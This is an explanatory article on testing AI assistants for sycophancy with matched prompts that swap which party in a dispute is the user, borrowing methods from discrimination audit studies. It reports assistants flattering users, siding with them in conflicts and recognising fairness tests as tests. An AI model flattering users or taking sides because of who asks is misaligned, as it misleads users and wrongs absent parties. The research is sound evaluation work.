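# Measuring sycophancy with matched pairs that swap the narrator's identity

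## Sycophancy and the idea of a matched pair

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, to agree with, flatter or validate its user to excess. In one form of it, a user describes their quarrel with someone, such as a neighbour over an overhanging tree, and the assistant may side with them just because they are the user. Researchers test for this with matched pairs, which are two prompts that are the same except for one attribute the researcher chooses. When the only difference is which party is the user, an impartial assistant should side with the same party both times.

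### Agreeing with an opinion and taking a side

Researchers do not share one definition of sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found the word used for behaviour as varied as accepting a false claim, over-praising the user and holding back criticism. They also asked 106 experts to rate 24 descriptions of AI behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Nearly all the experts (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they disagreed widely about which behaviours count. Shifting to match the user's stance on an interpersonal conflict averaged 1.34, so the experts on average considered it sycophantic, though less so than unwarranted praise (1.74).

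A model's sycophancy ranking can reverse depending on which behaviour is measured. Ye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which measures whether a model gives way to factual rebuttals, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a benchmark of social advice.

Agreement with a stated opinion is fairly simple to test. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of how sycophancy emerges during training, uses a test in which the user describes their background and beliefs, sets out an argument and asks which of two stances the model supports. An answer counts as sycophantic if it matches the user's beliefs.

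Taking the user's side in a conflict differs from agreeing with their stated opinion, because the user may have stated no opinion, or one that goes against their own interest. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told that they did what was right for them. The reply contradicts the user's stated opinion but still takes their side. Cheng and colleagues call this social sycophancy, meaning affirmation of the user's actions, perspective and self-image. *SyPS* (2026), a test of how much sycophancy depends on the wording of a prompt, scores the two behaviours separately. For a stated belief, the sycophantic answer is "agree", and for a conflict in which the user was at fault, it is that the user did nothing wrong.

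Both behaviours differ from kindness. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for sycophancy: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a flattering view of themselves; the answer shifts towards that cue; and the shift makes the answer less sound, for example less accurate, less independent or less consistent. A warm reply that leaves the verdict unchanged does not meet the third condition.

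### Effects on people who discuss a conflict

An assistant's bias towards the user would do little harm if people discounted its support. Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to test whether people do discount it. They published the results in *Science* in March 2026.

In two of the experiments, with 804 and 801 people, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from online forum posts whose readers had found the poster in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their conduct, wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, and rated on a seven-point scale how right they thought they were and how willing they were to make amends. In the remaining experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model that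 the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not.

Endorsement made people less willing to apologise, take the initiative or change their own behaviour. Compared with participants who met disapproval, their willingness was about 28% and 21% lower in the imagined conflicts and 10% lower in the live chat. Their sense of being in the right was 62% and 43% higher in the imagined conflicts and 25% higher in the live chat. In their written messages, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an endorsing one. Whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like made no significant difference to these effects, and neither did telling participants that a human had written it.

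The live chat is the most realistic of the three and shows the smallest effect, about half a point on the seven-point scale for willingness to make amends. The experiments had no neutral condition, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as quiet approval. The figures therefore show the difference between endorsement and disapproval, but not how much each contributes to it. All the outcomes are intentions and messages, and nobody followed up with participants to see whether they apologised in real life.

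Participants also rated the endorsing replies as better and said they would be more likely to come back. According to Stanford's own account of the study, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, they judged the sycophantic and non-sycophantic models equally objective. Users are therefore poorly placed to notice the bias themselves.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) provides some evidence of how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use. In conversations from March and April 2026, an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of those in which people sought personal guidance and in 25% of those about relationships. Often Claude had declared the absent person to be at fault after hearing only the user's side. The company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, on relationship guidance. This method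 is limited because the absent partner is sometimes in the wrong, and the single conversation the classifier reads doesn't show what Claude would have told the partner.

### Why disputes are hard to score

A grader can mark arithmetic against an answer key. Everyday moral disagreements, as Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, note, do not generally have answers that anyone can verify independently. Many researchers use the verdict of a crowd instead, and the crowd is very often r/AmItheAsshole, a forum on the website Reddit with 2.8 million weekly visitors. People describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers reply with one of five labels:

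| Label | Stands for | Who is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| YTA | You're the Asshole | The poster |
| NTA | Not the Asshole | Not the poster |
| ESH | Everyone Sucks Here | Everyone involved |
| NAH | No Assholes Here | Nobody |
| INFO | More information needed | Undecided |

After 18 hours, a bot takes the label from the highest-scored comment and attaches it to the post as the verdict (*Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*, 2022).

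This gives researchers thousands of real disputes with a verdict on each, but the verdicts are a weak standard for judging a model's answers. Readers may have split almost evenly, and then it is hard to call either verdict an error. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared ten language models with forum readers on 1,618 dilemmas and found close agreement only where the readers agreed with each other. Where readers divided almost evenly, the share of "acceptable" judgments from GPT models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average.

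People's verdicts can change too. When Chen and colleagues showed participants how forum readers had split over a dilemma, the participants changed or became less confident in 15.9% of their judgments, compared with 5.3% in a control group that wasn't shown the split.

Researchers also handle the labels differently. Russo and colleagues keep only YTA and NTA. Chen and colleagues merge the labels into two groups, counting ESH with YTA as "at fault" and NAH with NTA as "not at fault". *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) keeps all five labels in its dataset of 2,939 posts from early 2025.

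The loss of NAH matters most for a test of side-taking. Suppose a mother and her teenage child each describe the same evening to an assistant that can answer only YTA or NTA, and it answers NTA to both. The assistant may be telling each of them what they want to hear, or it may have consistently judged that nobody did anything wrong and had no label for that.

Even if the crowd always judged correctly, comparing a model with the crowd would not show whether the model favors its user. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on 2,000 posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models affirmed the poster's conduct in 51% of cases on average and were clearly more lenient than the forum. But the poster is the user in every prompt, so an assistant that excuses everybody could produce the same figure as one that excuses only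 its user. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to put the other party in the user's place.

### Two flatmates and the washing-up

A matched pair does this, and it needs no answer key. Take a short dispute, written in the third person:

*Robin and Sam share a flat. Robin washes up as soon as dinner is over. Sam leaves the pans to soak and washes them in the morning. Robin has asked Sam to do it the same evening, and Sam has refused. Which of them is being more unreasonable?*

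A researcher sends this text to the assistant in three new conversations, once on its own, once with only "I am Robin" added at the start, and once with only "I am Sam" added. People will disagree about the pans, but the researcher does not need to decide who is right. Who is typing is not evidence about the washing-up, so the assistant should side with the same flatmate every time, whether that is Robin or Sam.

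The prompt with the text alone is the blinded version. It presents the same dispute without indicating which party, if either, is the user. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) blinded 60 disputes, including one about flatmates and dirty dishes, by replacing "my side" and "their side" with arbitrary labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". They connect the method to philosophy's impartial spectator, who looks at a quarrel without knowing which party is "me".

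The prompts that begin "I am Robin" and "I am Sam" form the matched pair. If they receive different verdicts on the same conduct, the pair is a flip. Suppose that the blinded version comes out in Robin's favour. There are then four possible results:

| Verdict when Robin is the user | Verdict when Sam is the user | Result |
|---|---|---|
| For Robin | For Robin | No flip |
| For Robin | For Sam | Flip towards the user |
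| For Sam | For Robin | Flip against the user |
| For Sam | For Sam | No flip, but both verdicts differ from the blinded one |

When the verdict flips towards the user, the blinded version shows which narrator changed the verdict, which the pair alone cannot show. Here the assistant would have found for Robin anyway and changed its verdict only for Sam. The blinded version also reveals the odd result in the last row, where the pair looks consistent even though mentioning a user changed the verdict.

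One flip proves little, since an assistant can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs. Researchers therefore collect many disputes and compute the net shift, which is the number of flips towards the user minus the number against, divided by the number of pairs. If 100 pairs yield 25 flips towards the user and 5 against, the net shift is 20% towards the user.

The net shift can hide flips that cancel each other out. An assistant with 15 flips in each direction has a net shift of zero, though it changed its verdict in 30 disputes out of 100. Those changes are still a fault if they depend on who is asking and not just on chance. Christian and Mazor argue that a bias in favour of one user does not make up for a bias against another, because each verdict can harm somebody. A test should report the flips in each direction as well as the difference between them.

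Consistency is also a low standard, because a matched pair can show that the user's identity changed the verdict but not that the verdict was good. An assistant that blamed both flatmates equally in every dispute would give the same verdict whoever was narrating, and so would one that applied the same terrible judgment to everyone.

### Party swaps and attribute swaps

Changing "I am Robin" to "I am Sam" is a party swap. The text of the dispute stays fixed, but a different party becomes the user. This tests whether the assistant favours whoever is asking. Researchers can also use the same dispute, keep Robin as the user, and change only whether Robin is a man or a woman, or whether Robin mentions voting for the left or the right. This is an attribute swap, and it tests whether the assistant treats people differently because of a trait.

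A difference between the verdicts for a male and a female Robin may well be discrimination, but it is not in itself sycophancy, because Robin is the user in both prompts and has the same interest in winning. Either bias can occur without the other. An assistant could side with every user against every flatmate, regardless of gender, and show a large shift under a party swap but none under an attribute swap. Another could be neutral between the user and the other party and still judge men more harshly. An assistant might also favour its user only when the user is a woman, and a researcher would have to combine the two swaps to detect this.

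Existing work treats these as separate influences. Christian and Mazor built one dataset for the party swap and another for race and gender. In its summary of earlier findings, *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) distinguishes the effect of grammatical person ("I believe" versus "they believe") from the effect of the user's demographic characteristics.

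Politics is harder to classify, because a user's politics is a trait and also a strong hint about their opinions. If an assistant supports a tax cut for a conservative user and opposes it for a progressive one, it is probably matching its answer to the opinion it expects the user to hold, which is stated-opinion sycophancy. Political parties don't divide over whether pans should soak overnight, so a verdict that changed with Robin's vote would look more like favour or prejudice towards a political group. Social scientists faced much the same problem long before AI assistants existed, in audit studies of discrimination by employers and landlords.

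## Audit studies of discrimination and their method

In an audit study, researchers present employers or landlords with applicants who are alike except for one trait, such as race, and compare how the applicants fare. Researchers turned to this method because ordinary employment data cannot show whether employers discriminate. A survey may show that Black and white workers with the same education earn different wages, but employers saw things that the survey did not record, which could explain the gap. In an audit, researchers invent the applicants, so they control how the applicants differ.

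### Trained testers and written applications

The older form of audit study uses human testers. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025) traces it to the civil rights movement. Researchers choose two testers of different races, match them on features such as height, age, dialect and dress, and train them for several days to interview alike. Both then apply for the same job, and the researchers record who gets an offer.

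Bertrand and Mullainathan describe the weaknesses of this approach in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). Training cannot remove every difference between two people. Testers also know the study's purpose, and one who expects discrimination may behave differently in the interview. In one audit from 1991, the training began with an introduction to employment discrimination. Because testers are expensive, a study can afford only a few pairs, so one badly matched pair can determine the whole result.

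In the written form, the researcher sends out résumés or rental enquiries from fictitious applicants and signals each applicant's group with a name. Neumark and Rich, in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (2019), call this a correspondence study and reserve "audit" for studies with in-person testers, though many researchers use "audit" for both. Because no one appears in person, an applicant's manner cannot affect the result, and the low cost allows thousands of applications. But the researcher learns only who gets a callback (an invitation to interview), not who gets the job, and a name may suggest social class as well as race.

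### Two experiments with names on résumés

Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for jobs in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. They took distinctively Black and white names from Massachusetts birth certificates and checked with people in Chicago that the names conveyed the intended race. Most employers received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. Within each quality level, the researchers randomly assigned one résumé a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh.

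The researchers sent 4,870 résumés, half with white names and half with Black names. The white names drew callbacks 9.65% of the time (about one per 10 applications) and the Black names 6.45% (about one per 15), a gap of 3.2 percentage points.

They also counted the results by advertisement. For 83% of advertisements the employer called nobody, and for another 5% it called equal numbers from each group. Employers favoured the white applicants for 8.4% of advertisements and the Black applicants for 3.5%. The difference is 4.9 percentage points, calculated in the same way as the net shift for matched pairs.

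In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters ran a much larger experiment to find out whether discrimination is spread across employers or concentrated in a few. They applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each of 108 very large companies, with every job in a different county. Most of the 11,114 jobs received eight applications, in four pairs of one Black and one white name. They sent 83,643 applications in total. Employers responded within 30 days to 25.1% of applications with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, an estimated gap of 2.1 percentage points.

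The gap varied widely between companies. The most discriminatory fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating and expected at most 5% of those identifications to be wrong. The average gender gap was close to zero because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

The gaps in the two experiments are similar in percentage points but very different as proportions. White names brought 50% more callbacks in 2001–02 and only about 9% more in the later study. Kline and colleagues suggest that very large employers may be less biased, but they also note that their applicants were much more likely to get a response overall. A gap in callbacks therefore depends partly on how easily applicants meet the employer's standard.

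### Unequal spread and a cut-off

In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised an objection that applies even to a perfectly executed written audit. *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) sets it out formally. An employer cares both about qualities that the résumé shows, such as experience, and about qualities that it doesn't, such as reliability. The researcher makes the visible qualities equal for both groups, but employers have to guess at the hidden ones, and the guesses differ between employers.

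Now suppose employers think the two groups are equally good on average but believe the hidden part of applicants' quality varies more in one of them. They call back anyone whose overall quality seems to meet a fixed standard. If the résumés are modest, only applicants with an unusually good hidden part will meet it, and the group with the wider spread has more such applicants.

The effect can be large. Suppose the hidden part is normally distributed with a mean of 0 in both groups and a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 1.5 in group B. Given what the résumés show, an applicant needs a hidden part above 1.5 to get a callback. That cut-off is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for group A, and 6.7% of its applicants clear it. It is only one standard deviation above the mean for group B, and 15.9% clear it. Group B gets more than twice as many callbacks, even though employers apply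 the same standard to everyone and consider the groups equal on average.

A change in the quality of the résumés can remove or reverse the gap:

| Hidden quality needed for a callback | Group A (standard deviation 1) | Group B (standard deviation 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1.5 (modest résumés) | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| Above 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Above −1.5 (strong résumés) | 93.3% | 84.1% |

With strong résumés, an applicant fails only if the hidden part is very poor, and group B has more applicants like that too. An audit can therefore show discrimination in either direction where there is none, or hide discrimination that exists. Researchers usually cannot tell the direction of the error because they do not know how their invented applicants compare with real ones.

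How much this matters depends on what the audit is meant to measure. Neumark wants to know whether employers undervalue one group. He regards a gap caused by unequal spread as an artefact of giving all the invented applicants similar résumés, when real applicants differ widely. Kline and colleagues want to measure different treatment, whatever its motive, so they would count an employer who would have called Emily but did not call Lakisha, even if the reason was a belief about spread. The objection doesn't change that finding, but it weakens any inference from it about the employer's opinion of Black applicants or the size of the gap among real applicants.

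### Neumark's correction

Neumark's solution is to send résumés of more than one quality and measure how much callbacks change with quality in each group. Suppose a better résumé lowers the hidden quality needed for a callback from 1.5 to 1. Callbacks for group A rise from 6.7% to 15.9%, and those for group B from 15.9% to 25.2%. Both rise by about nine percentage points, so the raw rates do not show the difference in spread.

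Converting the rates into distances from the cut-off shows the difference. With the better résumé, group A moves from 1.5 to 1.0 of its own standard deviations below the cut-off, a change of 0.5. Group B moves from 1.0 to 0.67 of its own standard deviations below, a change of 0.33. If employers value the better résumé equally in both groups, the changes must differ because the groups' spreads differ, and group B's spread is 0.5 / 0.33, or 1.5, times as wide as group A's.

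The researcher can then put both groups on one scale by multiplying group B's starting distance of 1.0 by 1.5. The result is 1.5, the same as group A's distance, so the employers are holding both groups to the same standard. If the result had been 1.8, the employers would have been marking down every applicant from group B by 0.3.

Neumark estimates all of this at once with a heteroskedastic probit, a statistical model of yes-or-no outcomes that allows the spread to differ between groups. The method assumes that employers use a cut-off, that the hidden part is normally distributed and that at least one qualification is worth the same whoever holds it. The last assumption fails if, for example, employers give Black applicants less credit for every qualification on the résumé. A study that varies several qualifications can partly check this assumption, because each should imply the same ratio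 of spreads.

Bertrand and Mullainathan had varied the quality of their résumés for a different reason, so Neumark could apply the correction to their data. Without the correction, a Black name lowered the chance of a callback by 3.0 percentage points. After he removed the effect of unequal spread, the estimate was 5.4 to 8.6 points, depending on the specification. The hidden part appeared to vary 1.15 to 1.37 times as much for Black applicants. If the résumés were modest, this would have helped Black applicants and masked some of the discrimination. The corrected effects are imprecise, with standard errors of about four points, and the difference in spread is not statistically significant.

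Neumark and Rich later applied the correction to ten experiments. The four housing experiments still showed discrimination, but just over half of the estimates from the six employment experiments fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. In Belgium, a gap of 8.2 points against Turkish applicants became a statistically insignificant 4.4 points in their favour. In Sweden, the gap against Middle Eastern applicants grew from 9.5 points to 10.2. Some results lost significance only because the correction is imprecise. For instance, the gap against Pakistani applicants in Canada stayed above seven points, but its standard error grew to nearly eight.

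### Sending both applications to one employer

A researcher also has to decide whether to send each employer both applications in a pair or only one. Employers differ greatly in how often they call applicants. Sending both applications to the same employer removes these differences from the comparison, because both are for the same vacancy and are judged by the same standard. The researcher can also count how many employers favoured each group, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did.

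However, the employer may notice the test. Two identical résumés under different names would give it away, so the applications have to differ in wording, layout and work history, and the researcher relies on chance to balance these differences over many pairs. Kline and colleagues also left a day or two between pairs to avoid detection. Applications to the same employer may also affect each other if a callback for the first applicant fills the last interview slot.

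If each employer receives only one application, the applications can be identical apart from the name, because no employer sees two to compare. Three of the four housing experiments that Neumark and Rich re-examined used this design, with a single enquiry to each landlord. But the researcher is then comparing different landlords and needs more of them to average out their differences. The researcher also cannot observe a flip, because no landlord answers both versions.

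### From employers to language models

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to language models. The researchers made eight versions of each of 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, changing names and pronouns to suggest four racial groups and two genders. They asked eight models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to rate every version from 1 to 5. The models generally gave moderately higher ratings to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates than to white ones.

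Salinas and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about a named person, such as what salary to offer or how much to pay for a bicycle. Their main dataset has 168,000 answers, 100 for each combination of 42 prompts and 40 names. Names associated with Black women led to the least favourable advice. Adding a relevant figure to the prompt, such as the person's previous salary, removed the disparity in most scenarios. The two studies used different tasks, so both can be right, but neither shows which group language models favour in general.

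Both studies also address the problem of cut-offs. Before changing any names, Gaebler and colleagues looked at GPT-3.5's ratings of the original applications. If only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants. If a 4 was enough, white applicants passed more often, and if a 3 was enough, the rates were nearly equal. The estimates are imprecise, but the direction of the gap depended on the cut-off. Salinas and colleagues asked for numbers instead of yes-or-no answers partly to avoid this kind of problem. They suggest that an earlier audit may have missed racial and gender bias because its yes-or-no measure was too coarse.

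In June 2026, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, reported an audit on the scale of the largest field experiments. They took 6,006 real job postings and wrote four pairs of applicants for each, which made 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and only their names differed. Fourteen models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, answered yes or no to whether each applicant should get a phone interview. Results for five of them show the range:

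| Model | Release | Share of "yes" answers | White minus Black, in percentage points | Pairs favouring the white name | Pairs favouring the Black name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | 953 | 443 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | 404 | 571 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | 871 | 904 |
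| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | 511 | 895 |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names by about as much as the employers that Kline and colleagues tested. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no significant gap. For two of the nine, the result is no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how developers train models after the initial training on text, but they did not test this explanation, and GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model in their study released before 2024.

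GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to the two applicants in 1,775 pairs (7.4%), but the differences almost cancel out, so the model looks neutral on average. These differences may be reactions to particular names that have nothing to do with race, and comparing two white names would help to test this. Across all the models, the share of "yes" answers ranged from 13% to 91%, which means that similar résumés were far above one model's threshold for a "yes" and far below another's. Gao and colleagues do not apply Neumark's correction, so the sizes of the gaps are hard to compare between models.

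Young and Matthews (2026) deal more directly with random variation in their medical audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* They changed the race and sex of patients in descriptions of painful conditions, then compared each version with the white male version of the same case, using the same seed (a number that fixes the random choices a model makes as it writes). They also measured how often a model changed its answer when the prompt stayed the same. In their larger study, which covered 17 models, none of the 1,386 comparisons between patients remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

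Their evidence is much stronger for graded answers than for decisions. They could rule out differences of more than one point on a 0-to-10 pain scale. Their smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a strong opioid was recommended.

### An assistant as the judge of a dispute

An AI assistant is in some ways a better subject for an audit than an employer. A researcher can put both versions of a dispute to the same model in separate conversations, with any memory feature switched off, so that the first conversation doesn't affect the second answer. The researcher therefore doesn't have to choose between using the same judge and using the same text. The testers don't differ either, because the user is represented only by a line such as "I am Robin". The researcher can also repeat each version as often as the budget allows.

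The cut-off remains, because the assistant's leaning is a matter of degree but its verdict must be for either Robin or Sam. Suppose that its leaning in the flatmates' dispute varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1, that it finds for Robin whenever the leaning is above 0, and that the leaning always shifts by 0.3 towards whichever flatmate is the user. If the average leaning without a user is 0, the assistant finds for Robin 61.8% of the time when Robin is the user and 38.2% when Sam is, a difference of 23.6 points. If Robin has a much stronger case and the average leaning is 2, the figures are 98.9% and 95.5%, a difference of 3.4 points. The same favouritism therefore has about seven times as large an effect on the verdict in the close dispute.

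An assistant will seem more impartial when tested on one-sided disputes than on close ones, so two studies that use different disputes cannot be compared on their net shift alone.

Unequal spread can also distort the comparison, especially when a researcher changes a trait such as gender. If an assistant's leanings vary more from run to run when the user is a woman, it could blame women in 15.9% of disputes and men in 6.7% while being no harsher on women on average. The women who get a different verdict would still have been treated differently, but because of inconsistency rather than a constant bias against women. To tell the two apart, a researcher can follow Neumark and vary the strength of the user's case from clearly right to clearly wrong. Greater inconsistency would make the assistant blame women more often than men when their case is strong and less often when it is weak, whereas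 a constant bias against women would raise their rate of blame in both.

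## Recording verdicts and computing the difference

Before running a matched-pair test, a researcher has to decide whether the assistant will answer in single words, numbers, rankings or ordinary prose. Some of these forms reveal small leanings that others miss. The researcher then has to reduce a few hundred pairs of answers to one or two figures, and the choice of figure can make the same favouritism look small or large.

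### One-word answers and log-odds

The simplest method is to ask for one word. Christian and Mazor told their models to answer only "You" or "Them". Nobody has to interpret the answer, so the scoring adds no errors. But one word doesn't show how close the decision was. An assistant that barely favours Robin in one version and strongly favours Robin in the other picks Robin both times. Real users also tend to get several paragraphs of advice, which may lean further towards them than a forced one-word verdict would.

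The model's probabilities supply some of the missing detail. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and then picking one. The log-odds compare the probabilities of the two answer words:

log-odds = ln( P("You") / P("Them") )

A value of 0 means the model is evenly balanced, and a positive value means it leans towards the user. If "You" has a probability of 73% and "Them" 27%, the log-odds are about 1. An increase of 1 raises the probability of "You" from 50% to 73%, but from 99.9% to only 99.96%. Log-odds can therefore reveal favouritism in one-sided disputes, where the verdict hardly ever changes, but a large shift in log-odds may not change any verdicts.

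For GPT-4.1, Christian and Mazor could obtain probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. If an answer word was not among them, they used the probability of the 20th token instead. The missing word cannot be more likely than that, so this method understates how strongly the model favors the other answer. GPT-4.1's probabilities also varied substantially between identical requests, so they averaged the results of 50 requests for each prompt.

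Some developers do not release these probabilities. The method also works poorly for models that reason at length before answering, because the reasoning has usually determined the verdict before the model writes the answer word. In either case, the researcher can run the same prompt many times and record how often the model sides with the user.

### Ratings and rankings

A rating records degree even when the researcher can't access the probabilities. The researcher might ask how far each flatmate is in the wrong, from 1 to 10. Separate ratings also distinguish a dispute in which both behaved badly from one in which neither did. Young and Matthews could rule out much smaller differences with pain ratings than with yes-or-no decisions about opioids. But a rating can move by half a point without any change in the advice, so the researcher has to decide how large a difference matters.

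A ranking compares several people at once. Ranking only two parties amounts to choosing one of them, so researchers use rankings mainly for attribute swaps, where an assistant might rank four applicants with different names.

Some evidence suggests that the choice between rating and ranking can reverse a result. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) gave 14 models requests for help with rent, medical bills or education, under names that suggested different races. When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, Asian claimants scored 0.05 points higher than white claimants and Black claimants 0.09 points higher. When the models ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants came 0.067 positions below white claimants, and Black claimants did about as well as white ones.

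Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000 among the claimants. Nearly all the models gave everyone the same amount when the requests differed only in the name. When the requests also described different circumstances, the average gap between white claimants and the other groups was $121. The models may have recognised the first version as a test of bias, but equal shares are also the right answer to otherwise identical requests.

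### An audit with three answer formats

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and emergency medicine. They took 12 fictional profiles in each field and gave every profile 40 different names. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them, or ranked them in groups of four with ties allowed. The study used 40,726 requests. Before collecting data, Vohra and Ravikiran specified their main test, which was whether the gap between Black and white job applicants reversed between rating and ranking.

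The difference between the two formats was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17. Another 36 planned comparisons covered four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants) in three fields and three formats, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Black job applicants received ratings 0.047 points higher than white ones, about half the advantage that Lukk found, but this difference did not remain significant after the correction.

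The interval on the main test is wide enough to contain a reversal of the size Lukk reported. A follow-up with many more rankings limits any penalty for Black names in hiring to 0.052 positions, less than the 0.067 Lukk found for Asian claimants. In lending and medicine, the study could not rule out a penalty as large as Lukk's.

The largest effect in the study came from the order of the list. Applicants at the top of a list ranked 0.11 positions higher than they otherwise would have, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, although the difference between the two effects is within the margin of error. Order could also affect the verdicts in a test of disputes that presents two accounts one after the other, so each account should come first equally often.

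When four applications were identical apart from the names, the models tied them every time. They also tied every set that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence of special care about race. The models described 89% of both kinds of request as tests of fairness or bias when asked what the requests were for. An assistant that saw the "I am Robin" and "I am Sam" prompts together would probably notice the comparison too, and its consistency would then be little evidence that it isn't sycophantic. This is another reason to keep the two prompts in separate conversations.

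Vohra and Ravikiran also report their own mistake. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white ones. But the schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 on the original ratings, compared with 3.39 for those paired with white names. After they corrected for this, the effect of the new wording on the racial gap was 0.01 points.

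### Free text and a second model

The most realistic option is to let the assistant reply as it normally would and have a second model score the reply. The scorer can detect favouritism that a one-word verdict misses, such as criticism of the other party that goes beyond the evidence. But the scorer makes errors, and one of the most likely is mistaking sympathy for taking sides.

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) deal with this by giving each conversation two scores, one for yielding to the user and one for how well the assistant responds to the user's feelings. In one of their examples, a frustrated team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. An assistant that maintains that nobody has shown intent does well on the first score, but it does well on the second only if it also acknowledges the team lead's frustration.

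Scorers also differ in severity. In Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues' *Poli-Bias* (2026), seven models analysed fictional conflicts in which two countries swapped the roles of aggressor and target. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each pair of replies from 0 to 15 for unequal treatment of the two countries. A second scorer, GLM-4.7, gave scores 1.5 to 2.2 points higher but ranked the seven models in nearly the same order. Scores from different scorers are therefore hard to compare directly, even when they rank the models similarly.

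The scorer should not know which version of a prompt produced the reply. If it knows that Robin was the user, it may find favouritism towards Robin because it expects to, or it may itself favour the user. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), labels alone changed the scores that ten models gave to sets of story requirements chosen from a shared list. The models gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to sets labelled as another model's, regardless of who had actually chosen them. Without labels, they no longer favoured their own sets.

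Hiding labels does not always stop a model from favouring its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured this bias in eight models that ranked replies to medical questions. The bias was 1.24 positions with the names hidden, and showing the names changed it by only 0.09. Full medical answers may contain many clues to their source, whereas the material Chae and colleagues used had no writing style to recognise.

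A reply about a dispute can contain an even plainer clue, such as "you were right to be annoyed, Robin". The researcher can remove it by replacing "you" with the party's name, so that the scorer reads about Robin and Sam in the third person. When Abboud and colleagues tested whether models favour a user's own country, they likewise removed the line giving the user's nationality from the scenario they showed the scorer.

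Hiding the names of the countries in the conflict from the scorer hardly changed the size of the scores, which fell by 0.25 points out of 15 for countries in conflict or tension. The direction changed more. Among the pairs in which the scorer found that replies favoured either side, they favoured Israel in 78% with the names visible and 50% with the names hidden. This may be due to the scorer's own views or its legitimate knowledge of the countries, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Direction matters most in a test of side-taking, so the results may mislead even if the scorer is consistent about the size of a difference.

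### Flip rate, net shift and McNemar's test

Suppose a researcher runs party swaps on 200 disputes and records one verdict for each prompt. In 170 disputes, the assistant sides with the same party both times. In 24, it sides with whichever party is the user, and in the other 6, it sides with whichever party is not the user. Let *n* be the number of pairs, *t* the number of flips towards the user, and *a* the number of flips against the user.

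| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | (*t* + *a*) / *n* | 30 / 200 = 15% |
| Net shift | (*t* − *a*) / *n* | 18 / 200 = 9 percentage points |
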